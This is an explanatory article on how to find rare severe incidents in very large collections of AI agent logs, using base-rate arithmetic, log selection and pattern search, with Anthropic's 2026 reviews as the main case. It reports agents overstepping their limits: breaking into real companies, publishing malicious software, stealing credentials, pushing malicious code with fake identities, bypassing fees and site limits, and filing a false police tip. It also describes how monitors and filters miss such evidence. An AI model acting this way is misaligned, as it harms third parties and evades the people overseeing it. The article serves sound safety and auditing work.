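# Finding rare severe incidents in very large collections of AI agent logs

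## What agent logs contain and why rare incidents are hard to find in them

Finding rare severe incidents in AI agent logs means finding the few records in a very large collection that document a harmful action nobody authorised. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself. It reads an instruction, chooses a step, uses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. The organisations that train and test agents keep records of this work, which accumulate quickly. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 481 million of these records for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems. It found four incidents, all of which it already knew about.

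Rare incidents are hard to find in large collections of agent logs mainly because nearly everything in them is ordinary work. The other reason is that a harmful action can look like ordinary work.

### What a transcript holds

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end, and a *transcript* is the stored record of that run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are whatever the agent receives before it acts: the task, any constraints on it, the available tools and any standing instructions to the model. The execution is the loop in which the model writes, acts and reads the result. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade. A few lines from an invented transcript might look like this:

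| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Free up space for the test server. Delete its backups older than 90 days. |
| Reasoning | The backups are on store-2, which this machine can write to. I will remove the old files there. |
| Tool call | `find /mnt/store-2/backups -mtime +90 -delete` |
| Result | Exit code 0 (no error) |

The second row is the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The third is a request to the *scaffold*, the software around the model, which runs the command and returns the result. Kirgis and colleagues consider the reasoning especially useful to a later reader because intent often shows there before any action reflects it. But a model does not always write out all of its reasoning, as Anthropic warns in its own analysis of the four incidents.

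Real transcripts are far longer than four rows. Some loops end after a few tool calls, while others run for thousands of steps. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a model named Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions with no human message in between. It did not publish the malicious software package, which real machines then installed, until around action 1,400. The runs behind the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so carefully reading even one transcript is a substantial job.

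### Records that sit beside the transcript

A transcript can leave out much of what happened. *Transect* (2026), which presents software for analysing long agent runs, describes transcripts as the agent and sub-agent activity that is "recoverable from the source" log, so they omit anything the source didn't record. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "log" more broadly, for any record that the use of an AI system generates, including timestamps, error codes, file operations and network requests as well as prompts, model responses and tool outputs.

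Tool logs come from the tool or the machine it runs on. In the invented example, the transcript shows one command and an exit code, while a log on the storage server could list every file the command deleted. A reviewer would need that log to judge whether the deletion mattered.

Network records show which connections left a machine, whether or not the agent mentioned them, so they can reveal an incident before anybody opens a transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an example in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff read what the agent had been doing only after that. But a network record alone shows where a connection went and little about its purpose or who permitted it.

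An agent may delegate part of its task to subagents, whose actions are recorded in separate logs. If the parent agent's transcript contains only the delegated instruction and a summary of the outcome, a search of parent transcripts alone will miss the subagent's actions. Anthropic listed subagent logs separately when it described what its broad 2026 search covered.

### How an incident can pass for ordinary work

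An *incident* is one unauthorised event with effects on a real system or person. It may span several runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. Anthropic counts these as one incident, so its four incidents occupy seven runs. AISI counted individual actions instead. It catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and described them as a few connected behaviours. A claim that a search "found 90%" should therefore state whether it counts incidents, runs or actions. A reviewer has four chances to notice an incident spread over four transcripts, but those chances are not independent, because whatever disguises the incident in the first transcript probably disguises it in the others.

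Severity is also loosely defined, and the published reports grade it by judgement. AISI assessed each event by its potential for real-world harm, which is why its most serious case is a failed attempt. An agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to press for approval, and a human maintainer refused it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ranks incidents by impact, and its top incident is the attack by Opus 4.7, which reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Two months later, Anthropic was most worried by the malicious package from Mythos 5, because of how the model had behaved. These rankings are all reasonable, but they measure different things, and a search based on damage done could miss the failed attempt that AISI ranked highest.

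Final results can't replace reading the log because they don't show how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that would get the same pass-or-fail score, although one fails because of a small syntax error and the other fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository.

Reading the transcript may not show whether an incident occurred either. In the invented transcript, the command is routine housekeeping if store-2 holds only backups of the test server, but it destroys customers' backups if another team keeps them in the same folder. The transcript could be identical in both cases, because the agent never checked who owned the backups and the transcript doesn't include that information.

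Anthropic's incidents arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company over the internet and attacked that instead. The agent had been assigned to find and exploit weaknesses in the fictional target, but doing the same to the real company was a break-in. The instructions would also have misled a later reader, because they stated that the agent had no internet access when a misconfiguration had given it access. At AISI, the evaluators had allowed internet access on purpose, so identifying an incident depended on whom the agent contacted and what it tried to do there, rather than on whether it connected to the internet at all.

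Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes less dramatic cases from everyday software work, such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to alter the structure of a production database. Developers do all of these things legitimately, with the right branch, token or database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can screen actions with a classifier. According to its documentation, each organisation lists the code repositories, storage locations and domains it trusts, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible data leak. Someone who later reads the transcript without that list can't tell whether the organisation trusted the destination.

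### The arithmetic of a rare event

Take a store of 100 million transcripts, of which 10 contain an incident, one each. A reviewer, human or machine, reads all of them and flags the suspicious ones. It catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, which would be a very respectable performance in most settings. Every transcript then falls into one of four cells:

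| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100,000 | about 100,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 99,899,990 | about 99,899,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,999,990 | 100,000,000 |

The standard measures are ratios between these cells:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of transcripts that contain an incident | 1 in 10 million |
| Recall | Share of real incidents that the search finds | 90% |
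| Miss rate | Share of real incidents that the search does not find (one minus recall) | 10% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless transcripts that the reviewer flags | 0.1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all transcripts that the reviewer flags | about 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged transcripts that contain a real incident | about 0.009% |

A precision of 0.009% means that about one flag in 11,000 is a real incident, even though the reviewer performs well.

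The cause is the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is one in 10 million, the second term of the denominator is far larger than the first. Raising recall therefore barely improves precision. A reviewer that caught all 10 incidents would raise precision from 0.009% to 0.010%. Only a lower false alarm rate would raise precision much. For half of the flags to be genuine at 90% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 9 in 100 million, a factor of about 11,000.

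*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about 10 records. That base rate, 2 in 100,000, is 200 times higher than the one above. Even so, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer facing such odds to learn to ignore the alarms, though he based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. A team reviewing old transcripts works under less time pressure than an officer watching live alarms, but anyone would find it hard to stay attentive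 through 11,000 files per genuine case.

Axelsson also noted that because intrusions are so rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however good or bad the detector is. In the worked example, a reviewer that flags nothing is right about 99.99999% of the transcripts but misses every incident. Overall accuracy is therefore useless for judging a reviewer here, and so is the observation that the discarded transcripts look clean.

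False alarms are easy to check by hand in a small collection, but not in a very large one. Kirgis and colleagues advise anyone looking for a rare harmful act, such as an agent deleting a database, to concentrate on avoiding misses, because a person can easily check the few cases that come up. That is sound advice for a single benchmark. Dubois and colleagues illustrate their method with a database of 1,247 transcripts, in which a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one or two false alarms. In 100 million transcripts, the same rate would produce about 100,000. At an assumed ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about 16,700 hours, or about nine working years. Avoiding misses is still good advice at that size, but the search also has to remove most false alarms before people see them.

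### Why the search proceeds in stages

Cost also limits how many transcripts a language model can read. Even at one cent per transcript, reading 100 million would cost a million dollars, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having the best models read million-token transcripts repeatedly can be prohibitively expensive (a token is a word or part of one). A mechanical test for a word or web address costs almost nothing by comparison. *Transect* separates scanners that work without a model from scanners that call one. For rare behaviours, Dubois and colleagues recommend running a broad scanner first and then reviewing the flagged cases by hand. For instance, to find agents that cheat by searching the internet, one might first flag all internet use.

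A large search therefore runs in stages, each taking more effort per transcript and covering fewer transcripts than the last. In *preselection*, the searchers choose which transcripts to include in the set before reading any. A *pattern search* then automatically checks every transcript in the set for given words or character patterns. The matching transcripts go to a *model reviewer*, a language model that reads each one and scores or flags it. Finally, people confirm or reject the remaining transcripts, with help from network records, tool logs and the owners of the systems concerned.

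Suppose the pattern search in the worked example passes on 2% of the store, close to the share that Anthropic's first stage let through in 2026. The model reviewer then reads 2 million transcripts instead of 100 million and raises about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100,000. If the search keeps all 10 incidents, the reviewer still finds 9 of them, and about one flag in 220 is a real incident, a precision of about 0.45%. A small team can check that many flags. This precision estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a filter tends to pass on the harmless transcripts that most resemble incidents, and the reviewer will probably wrongly flag those more often than average ones.

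Losses compound when a search runs in stages. If the patterns keep only 8 of the 10 incidents and a reviewer has 90% recall, the expected yield is 7.2, and later stages cannot recover the two that the patterns dropped. Preselection carries the same risk more severely, because transcripts outside the selected set are never tested at all. Anthropic's first search in July 2026 missed one of the four incidents because it left out the relevant transcripts. The number of flags doesn't show how many incidents the search missed, so estimating recall requires separate evidence, such as a sample of the transcripts that the search discarded.

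## Choosing which logs to search, and how a whole set can be left out

In preselection, searchers choose which logs to search based on where they believe an incident could have happened, and they must choose when they know least about the incident. Anthropic's July 2026 review seems to have missed one of the four incidents at this step. The company noticed the gap only in August, while preparing files for an outside investigator.

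### From a list of log stores to a fixed set

Preselection begins with an inventory of the places that hold logs, and a large developer has many. When Anthropic widened its search after the July review, it included transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (a group that probes its models for dangerous abilities), evaluations unrelated to hacking, subagents, and reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. Outside companies may hold more records, because partners build some of the evaluations and help run them. The inventory should also include dates. Anthropic has run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and it has since added other benchmarks. An inventory that starts in 2026 would leave out most of the first year of these evaluations.

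The searchers then decide which runs could contain the kind of event they are looking for. They can use *metadata*, the labels attached to each run, such as its date, model, evaluation name and network settings. A single database query can apply a rule like "every cybersecurity evaluation since January whose environment allowed internet access". Anyone can repeat the query and get the same list, and can also list the runs it excluded. But labels usually describe how somebody meant to set up the run, so they may be wrong if the setup went wrong.

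They can also use an *agentic search*, in which a language model chooses its own queries and where to run them. Suppose the searchers ask a model to find every run in which an agent reached the internet. The model might list the folders in a log store, search for evaluations it can already name, open a few transcripts, find a real web address in one of them, and look for others like it. It stops when further queries find nothing new. Human investigators work in much the same way. The method works well on stores whose labels are inconsistent or missing, and it can be far quicker than reading everything.

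An agentic search's coverage depends on the path the model takes. If no query leads to a folder, the model never opens it, and its final answer looks the same as if the folder had been empty. A second run may cover different folders. The search also doesn't automatically list the transcripts it excluded, so nobody can sample them to see what they contain. Searchers can partly fix this by recording every query and every store the model opened, then comparing the totals with the inventory.

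Whichever method investigators use, they should finish by fixing the set of transcripts and recording the full list, the rule or queries that produced it, and the number of transcripts from each store. A report that somebody "reviewed 100,000 transcripts" is hard to interpret without that information.

Choosing logs carefully is worth the effort because a well-chosen set has a much higher base rate of incidents. In the set that Anthropic searched in July, 6 of 141,006 runs contained part of an incident, or about one in 23,500. In its later search of 481 million transcripts, 7 are known to, or about one in 69 million. A reviewer that read every transcript and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 141 false alarms in the smaller set, which one person could check within a week, and about 481,000 in the larger one.

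### How whole sets drop out

Searchers can easily leave out a whole set of logs. In a hypothetical example, they want every run in which an agent could have attacked a real system, and they use an inventory to select the runs whose environments are labeled as having internet access.

| Log store | Transcripts | Internet access, according to the label | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluations, current models | 120,000 | Yes | Yes |
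| Exercises on a partner's practice network | 30,000 | No | No |
| Cybersecurity evaluations, old checkpoints | 50,000 | Label missing | No |
| Subagent logs | 400,000 | Label missing | No |
| Runs at an outside testing body | Unknown | Unknown | No |

They could truthfully report that they had reviewed all 120,000 transcripts with a label for internet access, but transcripts in any of the other four rows might still contain an incident.

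The row for the partner's practice network is the most likely to mislead, because its label is present and plausible but may be false, as the instructions were in Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic says neither it nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration until monitoring revealed it in July. Searchers who trusted the intended settings would have excluded the runs in which something went wrong. They would also have excluded a large share of the material, because most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations are supposed to run offline. Network records, or real web addresses in the results of tool calls, are better evidence of internet access than the settings.

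A search can miss logs from old checkpoints because they may have internal names and sit in folders that nobody has opened for months. A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model from some point in its training, and a developer may test many before releasing one. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, and another involved an internal research model. A search by the names of released models could have missed both.

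Searchers may have no access to logs held by outside evaluators. AISI's catalogue of unsanctioned actions came from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic says its account of four incidents does not cover that case, so those four are not all the known incidents involving a Claude model. Each evaluator has to search its own logs or hand them over. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on August 31 that an "initial scan" of its evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. This result should be treated as provisional, because the scan was an initial one and METR did not describe the set it searched.

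Separate subagent logs are also easy to forget, but they don't explain Anthropic's gap, because each of its incidents involved a single instance of Claude.

A record can also be in the set but incomplete. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent roughly its first 1,800 actions attacking the fictional target it had permission to attack. It found the real company at about action 1,816, downloaded its users' email addresses soon afterwards, and deleted a user account at around action 1,911. The transcript ends a little after action 2,070. If a log store had kept only the first 1,800 actions to save space, a reader would have seen an unsuccessful exercise in which the model did nothing improper. An agentic search that read only the beginning of each transcript would also miss the attack on the real company. If a retention rule had already deleted the file,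 the only trace left would be a gap in the numbering, which someone would have to check to find.

Sometimes an organisation leaves a store of logs off the inventory because it has never considered that harm could occur there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The logs recorded conversations between models and paid contractors on the company's human feedback platforms, which Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered as a source of risk. The danger was misuse by people rather than an agent acting without permission. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to models there without the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record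 of flagged traffic, so a search that selected conversations by their flags would have returned nothing, which would have looked reassuring.

The raw conversations survived, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period and look for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The search covered everything from one store between two dates, so Anthropic didn't have to guess which contractors were suspicious. But somebody first had to discover that the store should be searched. According to The Next Web, Anthropic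 concluded that similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely.

### Why later stages cannot repair the loss

The loss is simple to express. Let *s* be the share of real incidents whose transcripts are in the selected set, and *r* the recall of everything the searchers do inside that set. Then

overall recall = *s* × *r*

A better filter, a more capable model or more human readers can raise *r* towards 100%, but none of them changes *s*.

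A low *s* is also hard to notice. Searchers can't detect it by randomly sampling the transcripts that the filter discarded, because those transcripts come from the set they searched. To learn about *s*, they have to sample the stores they left out or get evidence of an incident from outside the search, and they can do neither for records that no longer exist.

### The July 2026 review

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. It soon found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in six runs. On July 27 it notified the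 three affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the exercises. It published its findings on July 30.

In July, Anthropic described the set of 141,006 runs as evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", which most readers would have taken to mean all such runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes roughly 141,000 transcripts in which "we believed" Claude could have obtained access during a cyber evaluation. The words "we believed" change the description from a statement about the test environments to one about what Anthropic thought of those environments at the time.

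Anthropic says its July scan relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

Searching quickly was valuable because the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves. A slower search would have left them longer with leaked credentials and altered data. A search that finds three incidents in a day works well for warning victims, but it is a much weaker basis for saying how many incidents there were. The July post included a promise to update it if details changed, but gave no indication that the set might be incomplete.

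### The set that turned up in August

In July, Anthropic was discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. While assembling these transcripts in August, Anthropic came across a set that the July search had missed and that "also turned out to have internet access". It scanned this set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

The early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise when it accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times later in the run. In between, it found a way onto the internet and reached a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the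 machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the missing set also moved that date back by about three months.

Anthropic does not say outright which part of the July process failed. Its wording can support two readings:

- The agentic search determined which runs belonged to the set, and the January run never entered it.
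- The set was already fixed, and the agentic search passed over part of it while looking for incidents.

The first reading fits the text much better. The word "also" distinguishes the missed transcripts from the 141,000 that Anthropic already believed to have had internet access. Anthropic says it scanned the missed transcripts after finding them, which suggests that nobody had scanned them before. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* calls them a separate batch, but this is an interpretation of Anthropic's account, not independent evidence. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a reviewer opened the January transcript in July and judged it harmless. The mistake therefore seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to scan, and a more perceptive reader would not have prevented it.

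The July search found three of the four incidents now known (75%) and six of their seven runs (86%). Both percentages are upper limits on overall recall, because any incident still undiscovered would lower it. If selection was the only fault, *s* was 75% for these incidents and *r* was 100%.

In its description of the two searches, Anthropic doesn't say how large the missing set was or why the agentic search missed it. The run's age and the model's unfinished state are plausible causes, but this is a guess.

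However, a metadata rule might have caught the January run. All four incidents happened in environments that Irregular had built, and the January run left its practice network by the same route that the internal research model had used in one of the incidents found in July. By July 24, Anthropic knew of three incidents in Irregular's exercises and could have selected every run in Irregular's environments, regardless of the recorded settings or the model. The rule would have worked only if the labels identified Irregular and the old logs were in a store that somebody had listed. It also would not have helped before the first incident was discovered, when there was no reason to single out Irregular.

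The way the gap was found is consistent with this. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing to deliver transcripts to an outsider. Someone assembling all the relevant transcripts for a delivery has to go through them by source and account for each group, including groups nobody suspects, whereas an agentic search moves from one suspicious result to the next. Anthropic doesn't explain the discovery in these terms, but preparing the delivery seems to have provided the inventory that the July review lacked.

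### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic replaced the narrow set with what it calls an "intentionally wide net" of roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The main change was in how it looked for internet access. In July, Anthropic searched only runs whose environments it believed could have had access. The second search included runs without that test, then checked their transcripts for signs of access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. A wrong belief about an environment could therefore no longer exclude a run, provided that its logs were in the collection.

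| | July search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Sources | Cyber evaluations believed to allow internet access | Red-team work, many non-cyber evaluations, training environments, subagent logs "and more" |
| Method | Agentic search | Scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude |
| Passed to the second stage | Not applicable | 9.2 million (about 1.9%) |
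| Incidents found | 3, all new | 4, all already known |
| Runs in which they occurred | 6 | 7 |

Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, about 65 times as many as in the whole July set. The scan "re-identified the four incidents", but this is weak evidence that it would find incidents nobody knew of, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The four are also incidents rather than runs, so the scan needed to recognise only one of the four Opus 4.7 runs to re-identify that incident.

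The July search found three of the incidents, and a separate scan of the missing set found the fourth before the larger search began. The larger search covered 481 million transcripts and found no new incident of that severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly reported that the larger search had been needed to find the incidents.

That last qualification comes from Anthropic, which says the second search found "no other cases of similar or worse severity". That is narrower than saying there were only four incidents.

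The search may not have found every incident, because a transcript could have passed through the filter and the model that reviewed it could still have failed to flag it. Anthropic's tests suggest that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 transcript.

The claim also doesn't define its threshold for "similar". The four incidents differ a good deal, and Anthropic is less concerned about the January case than about the other three, so a case "similar" to the January run might be much less serious than the attack by Mythos 5. The term most naturally covers anything comparable to the mildest of the four, but this is ambiguous, and it is unclear how many lesser cases the scan found.

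Finally, the claim applies only to the transcripts in the collection. Anthropic says it included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team but only "many" of its non-cyber evaluations. The published list does not mention customer traffic or everyday use by Anthropic's own staff, although "and more" could cover either. The first stage narrowed the search further by looking for signs of internet access. An agent that deleted an internal database without contacting any outside address might leave no such sign, so the search provides little evidence about harm of that kind.

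### Later cases and the outside investigation

On October 9, a month after the September claim, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups them into four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins and says that those it has identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact.

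According to a White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic discovered these cases in late September, after it had published its claim about the 481 million transcripts. One of them had happened well before that, on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports, citing the police, that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28.

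This does not contradict the September claim if we accept Anthropic's grading of severity. The police treated the tip as spam and never forwarded it to their operations centre. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, and objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness. An organisation affected by an incident may set a different threshold for calling it serious.

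The police tip also shows how little one can infer from a large total. The run existed before either search began. It was not a cybersecurity evaluation, so the July set would have excluded it by design. The second search may also have left it out, since that search covered many non-cyber evaluations but apparently not all. If the run was included, its transcript would almost certainly have passed the first stage, because work on live web pages would leave a web address in the log. The reviewing model must then have either failed to flag it or graded it too low for anyone to follow up. The published accounts don't establish whether the run was left out or missed in review. The first problem would call for a fuller inventory of logs, and the second for a better reviewer. In another of the October cases, Mythos 5 used a token to query a state agency's database without paying. That happened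 during a company researcher's internal use of the model, and the published description of the second search doesn't mention logs of that kind.

METR's investigation could in principle examine the choice of which logs were searched. The agreement that Anthropic described in September gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. The investigation covers all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had examined only briefly. Access beyond the incident period is important for completeness because METR could not look for a fifth incident if it received only the known transcripts.

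METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation by early November 2026, but two of its other publications on Anthropic could be mistaken for them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the company's August risk report for METR. They worked only from the internal version of that report and did not search the logs. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. On November 5, METR published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. Until METR reports on that investigation, the only evidence that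 the second search left out no important set comes from Anthropic.

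## Searching every log with words, patterns and learned rankings

Once searchers have chosen a set of transcripts, they usually start with a pattern search, which takes little enough compute to run on every transcript. It returns the same results every time and, unlike an agentic search, leaves a full list of the transcripts it rejected. The first stage of Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts looked for public IP addresses and web addresses, and appears to have been a pattern search.

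### How a pattern search works

The program treats each transcript in the same way:

1. It normalises the text, for example by converting everything to lower case and rejoining web addresses that a line break has split.
2. It tests the text against a list of patterns. A pattern may be a word, a phrase or a *regular expression*, which is a formula for a class of strings. The expression `(\d{1,3}\.){3}\d{1,3}` matches four groups of one to three digits with dots between them, the usual way of writing an IP address (the numerical address of a machine on a network).
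3. It counts the matches for each pattern and adds them up, often giving some patterns more weight than others.
4. It passes the transcript on if the total reaches a threshold.

Writing *n* for the number of matches for a pattern and *w* for that pattern's weight, the total is

score = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

In the simplest filter every weight is one and so is the threshold, so a single match is enough.

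Suppose searchers want every contact with the public internet. Their filter collects everything that matches the expression above, then drops any match containing a number over 255 and any address in a range reserved for private networks, such as those beginning with 10. It flags a line if anything is left. Here is the result for six invented lines:

| | Log line | Flagged | What the line records |
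|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tool: curl http://10.0.4.17/login` | No | Contact with a machine on the practice network |
| 2 | `tool: ssh admin@203.0.113.45` | Yes | A login to an outside machine (a hit) |
| 3 | `result: README: set the DNS server to 8.8.8.8` | Yes | An address quoted in documentation (a false alarm) |
| 4 | `tool: curl -A "Chrome/120.0.0.0" http://10.0.4.17/` | Yes | A browser's version number (a false alarm) |
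| 5 | `tool: publish_package(name="fastparse")` | No | An upload to a public software repository (a miss) |
| 6 | `reasoning: The file is probably in /root.` | No | No contact with anything |

(The address in line 2 comes from a range reserved for examples but counts as public here.) Two of the six lines record an action on the outside world, and the filter finds one of them, so its recall is 50%. One of its three flags is correct. The filter misses line 5 because the package's destination is already configured in the publishing tool, which never prints the address.

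Weights can remove some of the false alarms. If an address in a tool call scores three points, an address in a result scores one, and the threshold is three, line 3 drops out and line 4 stays. But the searchers would then miss any incident in which the agent ran a script and the outside address appeared only once, in the script's output.

In practice, a filter scores whole transcripts rather than single lines, and long transcripts are more likely to contain accidental matches. If each step of a harmless run has a 0.1% chance of producing a match, a run of 20 steps has about a 2% chance of at least one, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance. Dividing the score by transcript length would correct for this, but it would also lower the score of a long run that contains a short incident. The Opus 4.7 run described earlier, for example, contained about 1,800 actions against a permitted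 target before the model turned to the real company.

### Why patterns miss incidents

Word searches probably miss incidents most often because nobody foresaw the words the agent would use. For example, searchers may look for "exploit" and "unauthorised" in an agent's reasoning, while the agent writes "let me see if the default login works here".

Encoding is another cause of missed matches. The address 203.0.113.45 becomes `MjAzLjAuMTEzLjQ1` in base64, a common way of packing data into plain text, and many programs also accept the address as the single number 3405803821. The expression above matches neither. Ordinary software routinely encodes data, so an encoded address doesn't necessarily mean the agent is hiding something. Normalisation can undo the encodings that the searchers thought of, but it requires more computing.

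Logs may also hold only part of a tool's output. Suppose a network scan prints 5,000 lines and the log keeps the first 200. If the only public address was on line 3,412, no pattern can find it.

Sometimes a log contains all the evidence of an incident, but spread over many steps. For example, an agent might read a password from a file at step 40, save a machine's name in a variable at step 600, and run `ssh admin@$HOST` at step 900. No single step contains both a password and an outside address, so a rule that requires both in the same step will miss the run. Relaxing the rule to allow them anywhere in the transcript will flag many ordinary long runs.

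Finally, the harmful effect may never appear in the transcript. Suppose an agent uploads a changed configuration file, and the tool reports that it uploaded one file. Twenty minutes later, an automatic deployment job reads the file and deletes a database. The deletion is recorded in the deployment job's log, so searchers would have to look there.

### What a broader list costs

Searchers can reduce most of these losses by adding patterns, but each added pattern also lets through more harmless transcripts. The table below gives invented counts for the earlier store of 100 million transcripts with 10 incidents. It again assumes that each model review costs one cent and that the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts.

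| Patterns in the list | Transcripts passed on | Incidents kept | Cost of model review | False alarms left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "stolen" in the reasoning | 200,000 | 4 | $2,000 | 200 |
| Also public addresses in tool calls | 2 million | 8 | $20,000 | 2,000 |
| Also web and IP addresses anywhere | 15 million | 9 | $150,000 | 15,000 |
| Also the name of every tool that can reach outside | 40 million | 10 | $400,000 | 40,000 |

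Going from eight incidents to nine adds 13 million model reviews and about 13,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, those alarms would take one person more than 2,100 hours to check. That may still be worthwhile for a severe incident. In a real search, though, nobody can see the third column. Searchers know how many transcripts each list passes on and how much work the review takes, but they have to choose a list without knowing how many incidents it misses.

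Keyword lists used in practice vary widely in how many relevant documents they find and how much they filter out. Lawyers use them in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over documents the other has requested. Cormack and Grossman measured several such lists in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). One query with 98 terms found 99.1% of the relevant documents at a precision of 1.9%. Those figures imply that it returned about four-fifths of the 409,277 documents in the collection, so it filtered out little. A 46-term query in a different case returned about 4% of the collection and found only 25.9% of the relevant documents. The 99.1% may be too high, because it was measured against the documents that the original legal review had produced, and any relevant documents that review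 overlooked would not count as misses.

### Blair and Maron's test of full-text search

The best-known measurement of how much a word search misses comes from a large corporate lawsuit. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a database of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages). The defence lawyers searched it with STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word or combination of words in the full text.

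Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning the lawyer believed it had found at least that share.

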